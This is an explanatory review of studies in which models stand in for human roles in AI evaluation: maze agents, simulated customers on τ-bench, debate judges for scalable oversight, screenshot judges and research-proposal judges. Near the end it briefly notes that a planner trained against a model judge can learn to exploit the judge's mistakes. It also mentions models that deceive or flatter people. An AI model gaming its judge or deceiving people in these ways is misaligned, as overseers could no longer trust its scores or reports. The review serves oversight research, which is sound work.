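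The model sees each maze from above and has to reach a goal square. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, toggle something, or declare itself done. The instructions list these actions and the goal but don't explain what the objects do. Some mazes contain doors, which the model opens by holding the right key and toggling the door from the next square. Some contain gates, which it opens by standing on a switch and toggling the switch. Other mazes add useless objects, or mechanisms that only work in a certain order.

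A search program finds the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from any position. This gives partial credit for unfinished runs:

progress = 1 − (actions still needed at the end ÷ actions needed at the start)

An agent that starts 40 actions from the goal and stops 10 actions away scores 0.75. Opening a door counts as progress because it shortens the remaining route, but standing next to a goal behind a locked door earns little credit.

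The main test had 50 mazes. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, or 18 out of 100 attempts. All of their successes were in mazes without a switch:

| Model | Mazes without a switch | Mazes with a switch and gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 0 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 35 |
| three older models together | 6 of 45 | 0 of 105 |

The two newer models handled distance well, and each solved mazes that needed more than 75 actions. Both failed with switches because they treated switches like more familiar objects. Astra tried 63 times to pick up a switch and never toggled one while standing on it. Opus 5.5 tried 108 times to pick one up, and it aimed 199 of its 200 useless toggles at a gate, as if the gate were a door.

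They also got stuck in different ways. Astra walked in circles. In its last 30 steps, it covered a median of only seven squares, all of which it had visited before. Opus 5.5 repeated actions that had no effect, in particular trying to pick up keys from the next square, which works in a well-known earlier maze program but not in this one. The success rate alone doesn't show these differences, but a developer who knew about them might give Astra a record of where it has been and give Opus 5.5 a message when an action does nothing.

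Before the main test, the researchers tried different set-ups on 15 other mazes with the three older models. The models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when given both an image and a written description of the current position, but in only 5 without the description. The description works like a perfect observer, so removing it roughly tests what happens when the model takes over that role. The result suggests that having to read the image themselves hurt these models' performance far more than having to plan the route. They also did worse when they planned further ahead, with 27 successes when they chose one action at a time, 20 when they planned several steps per turn, and 11 when they had to write out the whole route at once.

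The main test has no human baseline, and its scores are low by design because it used images without descriptions. The researchers say models failed with switches because they didn't discover what a switch does. But the switch was the only unfamiliar mechanism tested, and its appearance (a circle on a tile) may have contributed. In the earlier trials, explaining every mechanism in the instructions didn't help the older models, which solved 25 mazes with the explanations and 27 without. Running Astra and Opus 5.5 on the switch mazes with the rules explained would be a simple way to test the researchers' explanation.

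For the refund shop, the nearest equivalent is an unfamiliar kind of photo. A model that describes broken glass well may still misinterpret a parcel's tilt indicator, which turns red when a courier has tipped the parcel over. The shop could include a few such photos in every stage of its test and give the planner a human description of them for comparison.

### Correcting one capability at a time

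*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of failures by correcting an agent's output partway through a run. Its method, CanTest, applies to agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. It divides each agent into four capabilities: perception, memory, planning and decision (choosing the next movement). Perception corresponds roughly to the refund shop's observer, planning to its planner and decision to its executor.

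CanTest works in four steps:

1. Generate directions that are likely to make the agent fail, and let it try to follow them.
2. Compare each capability's output with a reference. For example, an expert program with a complete map supplies the right route, and a separate image model labels the objects in view.
3. For each error, replace the faulty output with the reference and rerun the rest of the journey.
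4. If the corrected journey succeeds, count the error as a cause of the failure. If several errors qualify, blame the earliest.

Chen and colleagues checked the references by using them to repair the failed runs of three navigation agents. Between 81.30% and 96.69% of the repairs succeeded, depending on the agent and the capability. Corrections to decisions worked most often, at about 95%, and corrections to memory least often, at 81–84%. These repairs are stronger evidence for the references than reading the log would be.

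Perception caused the most failures for one agent, and planning caused the most for another. CanTest searches less for kinds of failure it has already found often, so that every capability gets enough tests. The failure counts are therefore a poor guide to how often each capability would fail in normal use.

A successful correction also doesn't mean that a better planner would have succeeded. The expert program has the whole map, while the agent sees only what is in front of it, so the corrected route may depend on information that no planner in the agent's position could have. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it corrected its planner using what the customer admitted a week later.

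### Replacing the people who chose the pictures

In all the tasks so far, somebody could say what a good result was. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, had no set target. Visitors chose the small computer-generated pictures they liked, the software produced altered versions of them, and the visitors chose again. They could also publish a result for other visitors to continue from. Over the years, abstract patterns turned into recognisable faces, cars and skulls.

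Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and put vision-language models in the visitors' place. The models took over these decisions:

- whether to continue from a published picture or start afresh
- which of the 15 pictures in each round should be the parents of the next
- when to use colour, and how strongly to alter the pictures
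- which picture to publish, and under what title
- how to rate other published pictures, from 1 to 5

Software still produced the altered versions, as it had on the original site. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions of 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated it six times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the results with the 9,758 pictures people had published.

The researchers used four measures. Object recall is how closely the best match in the collection resembles each of 1,824 everyday objects, with a separate best match for each object. Visual variety is how widely the pictures differ in appearance, and variety of meaning is how widely their model-written captions differ. Tree balance is how evenly new pictures descend from different older ones.

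| Who chose | Object recall | Visual variety | Variety of meaning | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| model, standard set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

In the standard set-up, the model was nearly as good as people at producing recognisable objects, but its pictures were hardly more varied than those chosen at random. It kept returning to the same few subjects, and its collections contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone. People also made bigger jumps between published pictures. The pictures leading to one human-made car showed a face, then an eye, then a frog. Those leading to a model's car showed an abstract bird, then a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

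In one variation, the parents in each round were random, but the model still decided which published pictures to continue from. Object recall fell from 0.087 to 0.082, close to the 0.080 of pure chance, so most of the model's advantage over chance on this measure came from choosing the parents.

Part of the difference between people and models may come from the set-up. The researchers fixed the length of the models' sessions because the models otherwise published almost at once, whereas human sessions varied in length, with a median of 11 rounds and one of 765. Earle and colleagues describe their agents as having no explicit objectives, but the instructions told the models to evolve pictures that resemble familiar objects. The rebuilt site also lacked tags, editors' picks and free browsing. The human record comes from people who played years earlier because they wanted to, so it is not an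 all-human baseline under the same conditions.

The original site also had many people in this role, while the replication used copies of one model. To imitate a crowd, the researchers gave each session one of up to 1,000 invented personalities, such as a bored teenager or someone who likes the texture of feathers. This raised the score for variety of meaning slightly above the human score. But 10–20% of the pictures in those collections were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret, which may have inflated the score by attracting many different captions.

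The same loss of variety could affect the refund shop. If its staff disagree about whether a hairline crack counts as damage, some customers with one will get a refund and others won't. A single model planner may refuse them all. The average success rate could stay the same while the mistakes fall on one group of customers.

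## Replacing the customer or other participants

A simulated customer takes part only in tests. It can still change the measured success rate as much as giving a work role to a model can, because the customer controls what the pipeline learns about a claim and when.

### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test with simulated customers. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One model is the agent and does both the planning and the executing. A second model plays the customer, and an ordinary program is the judge. One retail task runs like this:

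1. **The customer model gets a private instruction.** It is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Mei prefers whichever saves the most money, but wants to know both amounts. Mei is sad, in debt and very brief.
2. **The agent gets the shop's rules and a set of tools.** It doesn't see the instruction. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both.
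3. **They talk.** After each message from the customer, the agent can reply, look something up or change an order. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its use of the tools.
4. **The customer model ends the conversation** with a stop signal.
5. **The program checks the result.** The final database must match the only correct one, in which the shop has taken back the water bottle and refunded the right card. The agent's messages must also contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. If either check fails, the task fails.

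The conversation can take any course, but each instruction has to lead to a single correct outcome. This requirement makes scoring simple but excludes customers who haven't decided what they want. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that rarely or never succeeded.

The test still covers much of the agent's work when a model plays the customer. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The rules forbid changes but allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent has to find the booking, refuse the change, check whether 24 hours have passed and offer to cancel. However, the database check misses some mistakes, such as returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the rules.

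A simulated customer can also make the same request many times, which allows a test of consistency. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its average pass^8 was only about 25%. Newer agents do much better. The eight attempts differ only in the two models' random choices of words, so they are more like eight conversations with one customer than conversations with eight different customers.

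### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people from the United States play the customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 models play the same role. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the scoring stayed the same, so only the customer changed.

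The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse with four models that developers had trained to imitate users or people. These models didn't behave more like people on the other measures, so Zhou and colleagues think the agent did worse because the models were bad at following complicated instructions.

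The simulated customers were easier to deal with, partly because they gave more information at the start. They also wrote differently:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These figures are approximate because they come from matching words and phrases, but the conversations suggest the same thing. One person who wanted to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode when asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o made the same request in full sentences and needed three. In an airline task, a person kept repeating that the agent had the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised when its booking didn't match the trip, then asked the agent to add three bags to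 that booking anyway.

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] ÷ 6

- **D1 to D4** compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer asks for or expresses clarity, and reactions to errors. For each measured habit, if M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one, the score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H). The politeness figures above give 100 × 30.6 ÷ 64.3, or about 48.
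- **ECE**, the expected calibration error, compares outcomes. It sorts the tasks into five bands of difficulty, takes the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks.
- **Eval** compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent in a survey after each conversation.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, the average of its six component scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3). Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Communication style accounts for the largest part of the gap, with the simulator scoring 45.1 and people scoring 87.4.

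The index is a poor guide for someone who only wants to predict success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as people, but an index of only 60.3 because it didn't write like them. DeepSeek-V3.1 sounded more human but had a larger ECE, 0.119. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, well below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

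Telling the model to behave more like a person didn't help much. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

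Simulated customers are also unreliable as raters. GPT-5.1 found the agent much more human-like than people did. The people's own verdicts often contradicted the database check too. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in a third of those that passed. One possible reason is that customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent has ordered the wrong item. (Errors by model judges in general are the subject of "Replacing the judge".)

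The 63.6% figure may itself be too high for real customers, because a shop can't screen them the way the researchers screened participants. The researchers used a model to check the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the role and answered the survey carefully.

### Which tasks and which customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and used GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 retail tasks from *τ-bench*, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the agent's success rate in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

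The simulator underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Across countries, the simulator also overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, which would put it at the 0% level. Any new set of conversations would then tend to go better, and tasks at the 100% level would tend to go worse for the same reason. The fall from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, though it is based on only three tasks.

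This is consistent with the finding that simulators make the agent look too good. The 18 tasks have an average simulated success rate of 50%, while the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. Simulation was therefore too optimistic on average in both studies, by about 5 points in this one and up to 14 in the other. The studies used different agents, simulators and tasks, so the refund shop couldn't use either number to correct its own results.

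A simulated average can also match the human one by accident. Among white US participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly its average with simulated users. But at the separate levels of difficulty, the human and simulated results differed by an average of 11.7 points, and the overall averages matched because these differences nearly cancelled out.

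Among Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the average gap was 20.3 points. The difference in success between the two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 people made up the second of those groups. Race and dialect went together in the recruitment, so the study can't separate their effects. Only people aged 18 to 34 took part in all the countries:

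| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success | Average gap from simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

Simulation also changed who seemed to be at fault. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people playing the customer. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where they blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of cases. Some of these customer mistakes may come from the role-play, since a participant can forget a condition in somebody else's shopping list. Others are probably common in real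 life, and a good agent would catch them by asking questions.

Changing the simulator's instructions made it match some groups better and others worse. When the researchers limited its politeness, the average gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city made it more like Indian participants but less like Kenyan ones.

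### Keeping to the instructions

A simulated customer can sound human and still spoil a test, for instance by inventing an order number. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how well simulators follow their instructions, regardless of how human they seem. They ran seven simulators on 375 tasks in four areas of customer service, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. A model turned each task's instructions into a list of about six criteria, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving a phone number. A simulator's score is the share of its conversations that meet every criterion.

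The best simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 86.4%. The same agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which simulator it talked to. In 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, the simulator had broken at least one of its instructions.

The simulated customer's most common violation was giving information too early (480 cases). This hardly affected the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, because the customer had done part of its job. Abandoning or changing the customer's goal was rarer (134 cases) and lowered the agent's success rate by about 51 points.

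An over-helpful customer does more damage when the shop compares two planners that differ in how well they ask questions. Suppose 30% of real customers leave out the order number:

| Planner | Complete claims | Incomplete claims | Real mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

If the simulated customer always includes the number, replacing the human planner with a model appears to cause a loss of only 0.02, when the loss with real customers would be 0.12. Introducing simulated customers at the same stage as a model planner would therefore hide part of the loss, as introducing a new judge at that stage would.

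Other checks found very different error rates because they counted different things. In *AURA* (2025), researchers read 50 airline conversations from *τ-bench* and found that the simulator had departed from its instructions in 11 (22%). In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two annotators looked for errors serious enough to make a correct agent fail and found them in only 4 of 194 conversations. *τ²-Bench* (2025), which also lets the simulated customer use tools, reports no critical errors in its telephone-support tasks and attributes this to the tight limits on what the customer can do. Also in telephone support, Jain and Sandhu found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing the customer, broke an instruction in more than half of its conversations, though the agent succeeded in 94.7% of them.

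The scores in *UserProxyBench* are probably a little too high. The same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. For the telephone tasks, a program independently checked whether the customer had taken a required action, such as changing a setting on the phone. In 54 conversations the customer hadn't, but the model graded 23 of these as meeting every criterion.

### Other participants

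Models can also replace the participants in an experiment or group discussion, and the person who approves an agent's actions (see "Removing the supervisor").

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, used ten models to simulate the participants in 12 classic experiments on human judgment and social behaviour. They matched the original sample sizes and ran the original statistical tests on the answers. On a scale where 1 means the effects match the originals in pattern and size, the best set-up scored 0.265, while a repeat with people would score about 0.93. Giving each simulated participant an age, a job and similar details improved agreement about which effects exist for nine of the ten models, but adding a life story brought no further gain overall.

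Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, replaced participants in stages. Groups of 24 played a game for 40 rounds. In each round, a program paired the players at random, and both wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The human players earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be models, but not how many. The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of the final sentences:

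| Models in the group | People in the group | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 |

Comparing only the first and last groups would have shown almost no difference and missed the sharp drop in between. It would also have missed a change in what the players agreed on, unless somebody read the sentences. Groups with few models settled on descriptions such as "a sitting rabbit", while groups with 75% models settled on triangles and squares, and the people in them were less happy with the result.

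The experiment had 127 human participants, but only 79 were in these five groups, which implies one group per level. Players in a group copy one another, so 24 players don't provide 24 independent results, and one unusual group could produce a peak or a dip. The other 48 people were in three more groups with 33.3% models. Consensus was similarly low when the models were instructed to imitate their partners and lower still when they were instructed to keep their own wording, but it rose to 0.725 with a weaker model. The drop at 33.3% is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but it depends on the model, and the other levels had no additional groups.

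The refund shop might see a similar drop if it replaced its observers one at a time. For a while, the planner would read "hairline crack" in some descriptions and "linear surface defect" in others.

### Checking a simulator before relying on it

Simulated customers are cheap and always available. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, the simulated customer cost $0.23 per task and the agent $0.38. In *UserProxyBench*, Gemma-31B followed its instructions in 84.5% of conversations and cost less than two cents per conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less faithful and cost 18 cents. Simulating the customers in a thousand refund claims with Gemma-31B would cost the shop about $18. Seshadri and colleagues expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so a thousand claims would take people about 150 hours.

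The other advantage is repeatability. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, runs without people and uses fixed databases so that other researchers can repeat the test.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. For the refund shop, this could work as follows:

1. **Read some simulated conversations first.** Take 100 or so and mark each message as correct, harmlessly wrong or wrong enough to make a good pipeline fail. Fix the last kind before recruiting anyone.
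2. **Choose claims of every kind, easy and hard.** Judge their difficulty without using the simulator under test. Staff could rate them, or the shop could use runs with several other simulators.
3. **Recruit people who resemble the customers** in age, language and experience with chatbots. Give them the facts of the claim but not sentences to copy, and let them send bad photos.
4. **Keep two sets of people apart.** Use conversations with the first set to improve the simulator and conversations with the second to test it. If the second set is large enough, compare its two halves to see how much people differ among themselves.
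5. **Run the same pipeline with people and with the simulator.** Compare success at each level of difficulty and for each group of customers, as well as overall.
6. **Repeat this with at least two versions of the pipeline.** A simulator that overestimates both by ten points can still show which is better.
7. **Check again after changing the simulator's model or instructions.** Either change can shift the results by several points.

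By the earlier formula for comparing two success rates, the shop would need about 157 conversations with people and 157 with the simulator to detect a gap like the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. Showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points would take at least as many runs as the equivalence test for the observer. Twenty people with eight claims each would provide less evidence than 160 people with one claim each.

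If the simulator fails the check, the shop can still use it to look for faults. For example, if the pipeline refunds the wrong order when a simulated customer is polite and sends a sharp photo, the shop doesn't need a test with people to confirm the problem.

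## Replacing the judge

A judge decides whether the work succeeded or which answer is right, so a judge's mistakes can distort the results for every other role. Researchers have replaced the judge most thoroughly in AI debate. Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with two human debaters and a human judge, and models have since replaced first the debaters and then the judge.

### From human debaters to model judges

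*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as both debaters and judges. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. In a comparison setup called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

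Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have used. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. They introduced consultancy and the model debaters partway through the experiment, so the judges' growing experience may have affected these comparisons.

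All the judges at this stage were people, so the experiment could show whether a person can find the truth with the help of two skilled debaters, but not whether a model could.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The questions again came from stories that the judges couldn't read.

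| What the judge had to go on | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| debate | 88% | 76% |

People judged the debates 12 points more accurately than models did, but they were also 12 points ahead without hearing any arguments. Debate therefore helped both by 28 points, while consultancy helped people by 18 points and models by only six. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the human judges were the best 21 of 30 recruits and answered a smaller set of questions.

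The model judges tended to favour an answer because of its position or because the argument for it was longer. Khan and colleagues therefore showed them every debate twice, with the debaters in the opposite order the second time, and limited the length of the arguments.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as both debaters and judges. This made it possible to test four judges on nine sets of questions with about five million model calls, far more than people could have judged. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering without help. In mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and it lowered accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

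Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, so they couldn't tell whether people would have benefited more. They also noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than expected given its abilities, and suspected that models favour writing from their own family.

Debate accuracy was 84% with people in every role, 88% with model debaters and human judges, and 76% with models in both roles. The 88% and 76% figures come from the same experiment, but the 84% figure comes from a different one with other questions, judges and rules. The difference between 84% and 88% therefore doesn't measure the effect of replacing the debaters.

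### The same debates with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. No outside expert checked the statements.

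Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. A judge chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. Measuring the judge's accuracy before and after the debate separates the debate's effect from what the judge already knew.

The 507 people were spread over five experiments, and the main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people switched to the true statement and four switched to the false one. Among 80 people in consultancies, where a single expert tried to persuade them, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

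The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The 92 people started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy, about 47% to 68%, includes 50%. In two of the other experiments, people also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, and the final figure is clearly better than guessing.

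The models' results were mixed. These are the five larger commercial models, judging without any special instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
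| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only GPT-5.2's rise was statistically significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's fall came close. After debate, every model was still far more accurate than the human judges. A model judge would therefore be the better choice for accurate verdicts on these statements, even though debate helped most of the models less than it helped people.

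### What the judge already knew

The last two columns of the table suggest why people gained more. If a judge starts with accuracy a, and the debate corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones, the change in accuracy is

change = (1 − a) × r − a × h

For the 92 people, the gain is 0.59 × 0.35 − 0.41 × 0.11, or about 0.16. If they had started at 85%, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, the same rates would have produced a loss of about 0.04 (0.15 × 0.35 − 0.85 × 0.11). At these rates, debate helps only judges who start below about 75%.

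Starting accuracy therefore explains much of the contrast in the paper's title, but not all of it, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at the same accuracy and moved in opposite directions. The calculation also assumes that people who know a subject well are as easy to mislead as people who don't, which is unlikely.

Carro and colleagues suggest a related explanation: debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Khan and colleagues' model judges had no access to the story they were asked about, so the debaters' quotations were useful to them. In the newer experiment, most of the facts were probably already in the models' training data.

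To remove this head start, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to believe something true or false about the general subject, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points from debate and GPT-4o gained seven, which is similar to the gain for the 324 people. The other three models changed by less than two points.

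However, a model role-playing a false belief is a poor substitute for a person who doesn't know the answer. The judge's instructions were to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false viewpoint may have been following the first instruction.

Three small open models did worse after debate, mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. A developer could find this fault in an afternoon by swapping the order of the arguments, but from the average of the two figures would learn only that the model was a mediocre judge.

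### Panels of judges

Several judges can vote, which should cancel out some of their individual mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Discussion didn't help in the same way. Groups of people who talked for three to ten minutes went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

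Voting barely helped panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which went from 50.5% to 53.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Panels of seven were not reliably better. The verdict mostly followed the beliefs the researchers had assigned to the panel members. After the debate, panels of three were right 95.5% of the time when two members had been assigned the true belief, but 12.1% of the time when only one had.

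Discussion among identical models slightly worsened results, and requiring them to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only in mixed panels, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models. These judges also had different invented backgrounds, such as religion and political affiliation, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from the variety of models or of backgrounds.

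### Judging an agent from screenshots

In agent pipelines, a judge more often has to decide whether a task is finished. In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to judge agents that work on websites. The model read the task, the plans, every screenshot and the final answer, then gave a score of 1 for failure, 3 for partial success or 5 for full success. It scored each run three times, and the most common score counted.

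Three people scored a sample of the same runs. The model exactly matched their majority score in 88.3% of cases and was within one level of it in 96.7%. The remaining 3.3% are the most worrying, because the model rated a failure as a success or the reverse. The paper gives the sample size as 100, but neither percentage is possible with 100 runs. Both would fit a sample of 60, with 53 exact matches and 58 within one level.

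The judge's 88.3% agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs failed. If 70% had failed, a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people 70% of the time. The figure also doesn't show how often the judge accepted failures or rejected successes, and these errors have different effects.

Wu and colleagues also used this model to train the planner, by rewarding plans that led to high scores, and then to score the trained agent on two of their benchmarks. Such training can teach a planner to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as to plan better. A third benchmark provides a partial check, because a model compared the agent's answers with known correct ones. On its 100 Wikipedia tasks, training raised success by eight points for one planner and three for another, and lowered it by three for the last. These gains are smaller than most of those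 on the websites used in training, but that may be because the planners had never trained on Wikipedia.

### Judging research

A database entry or final screenshot can't show whether a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers first scored the proposals, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only preferences they described as strong.

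The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 tests out of 100, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The researchers' preferences are an uncertain standard, so a model could in principle disagree with the researchers and be right. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, and a reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

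Models had similar trouble judging management research. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to sort research proposals into four levels of quality. On average, the models were right 31% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Further training on journals' publication decisions improved their judgment, so part of the problem may be a lack of suitable examples. But a judge trained this way may also learn the journals' mistakes.

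Models have done much better at producing research when a reliable measure of success already exists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents propose training methods and data, and public benchmarks measure whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

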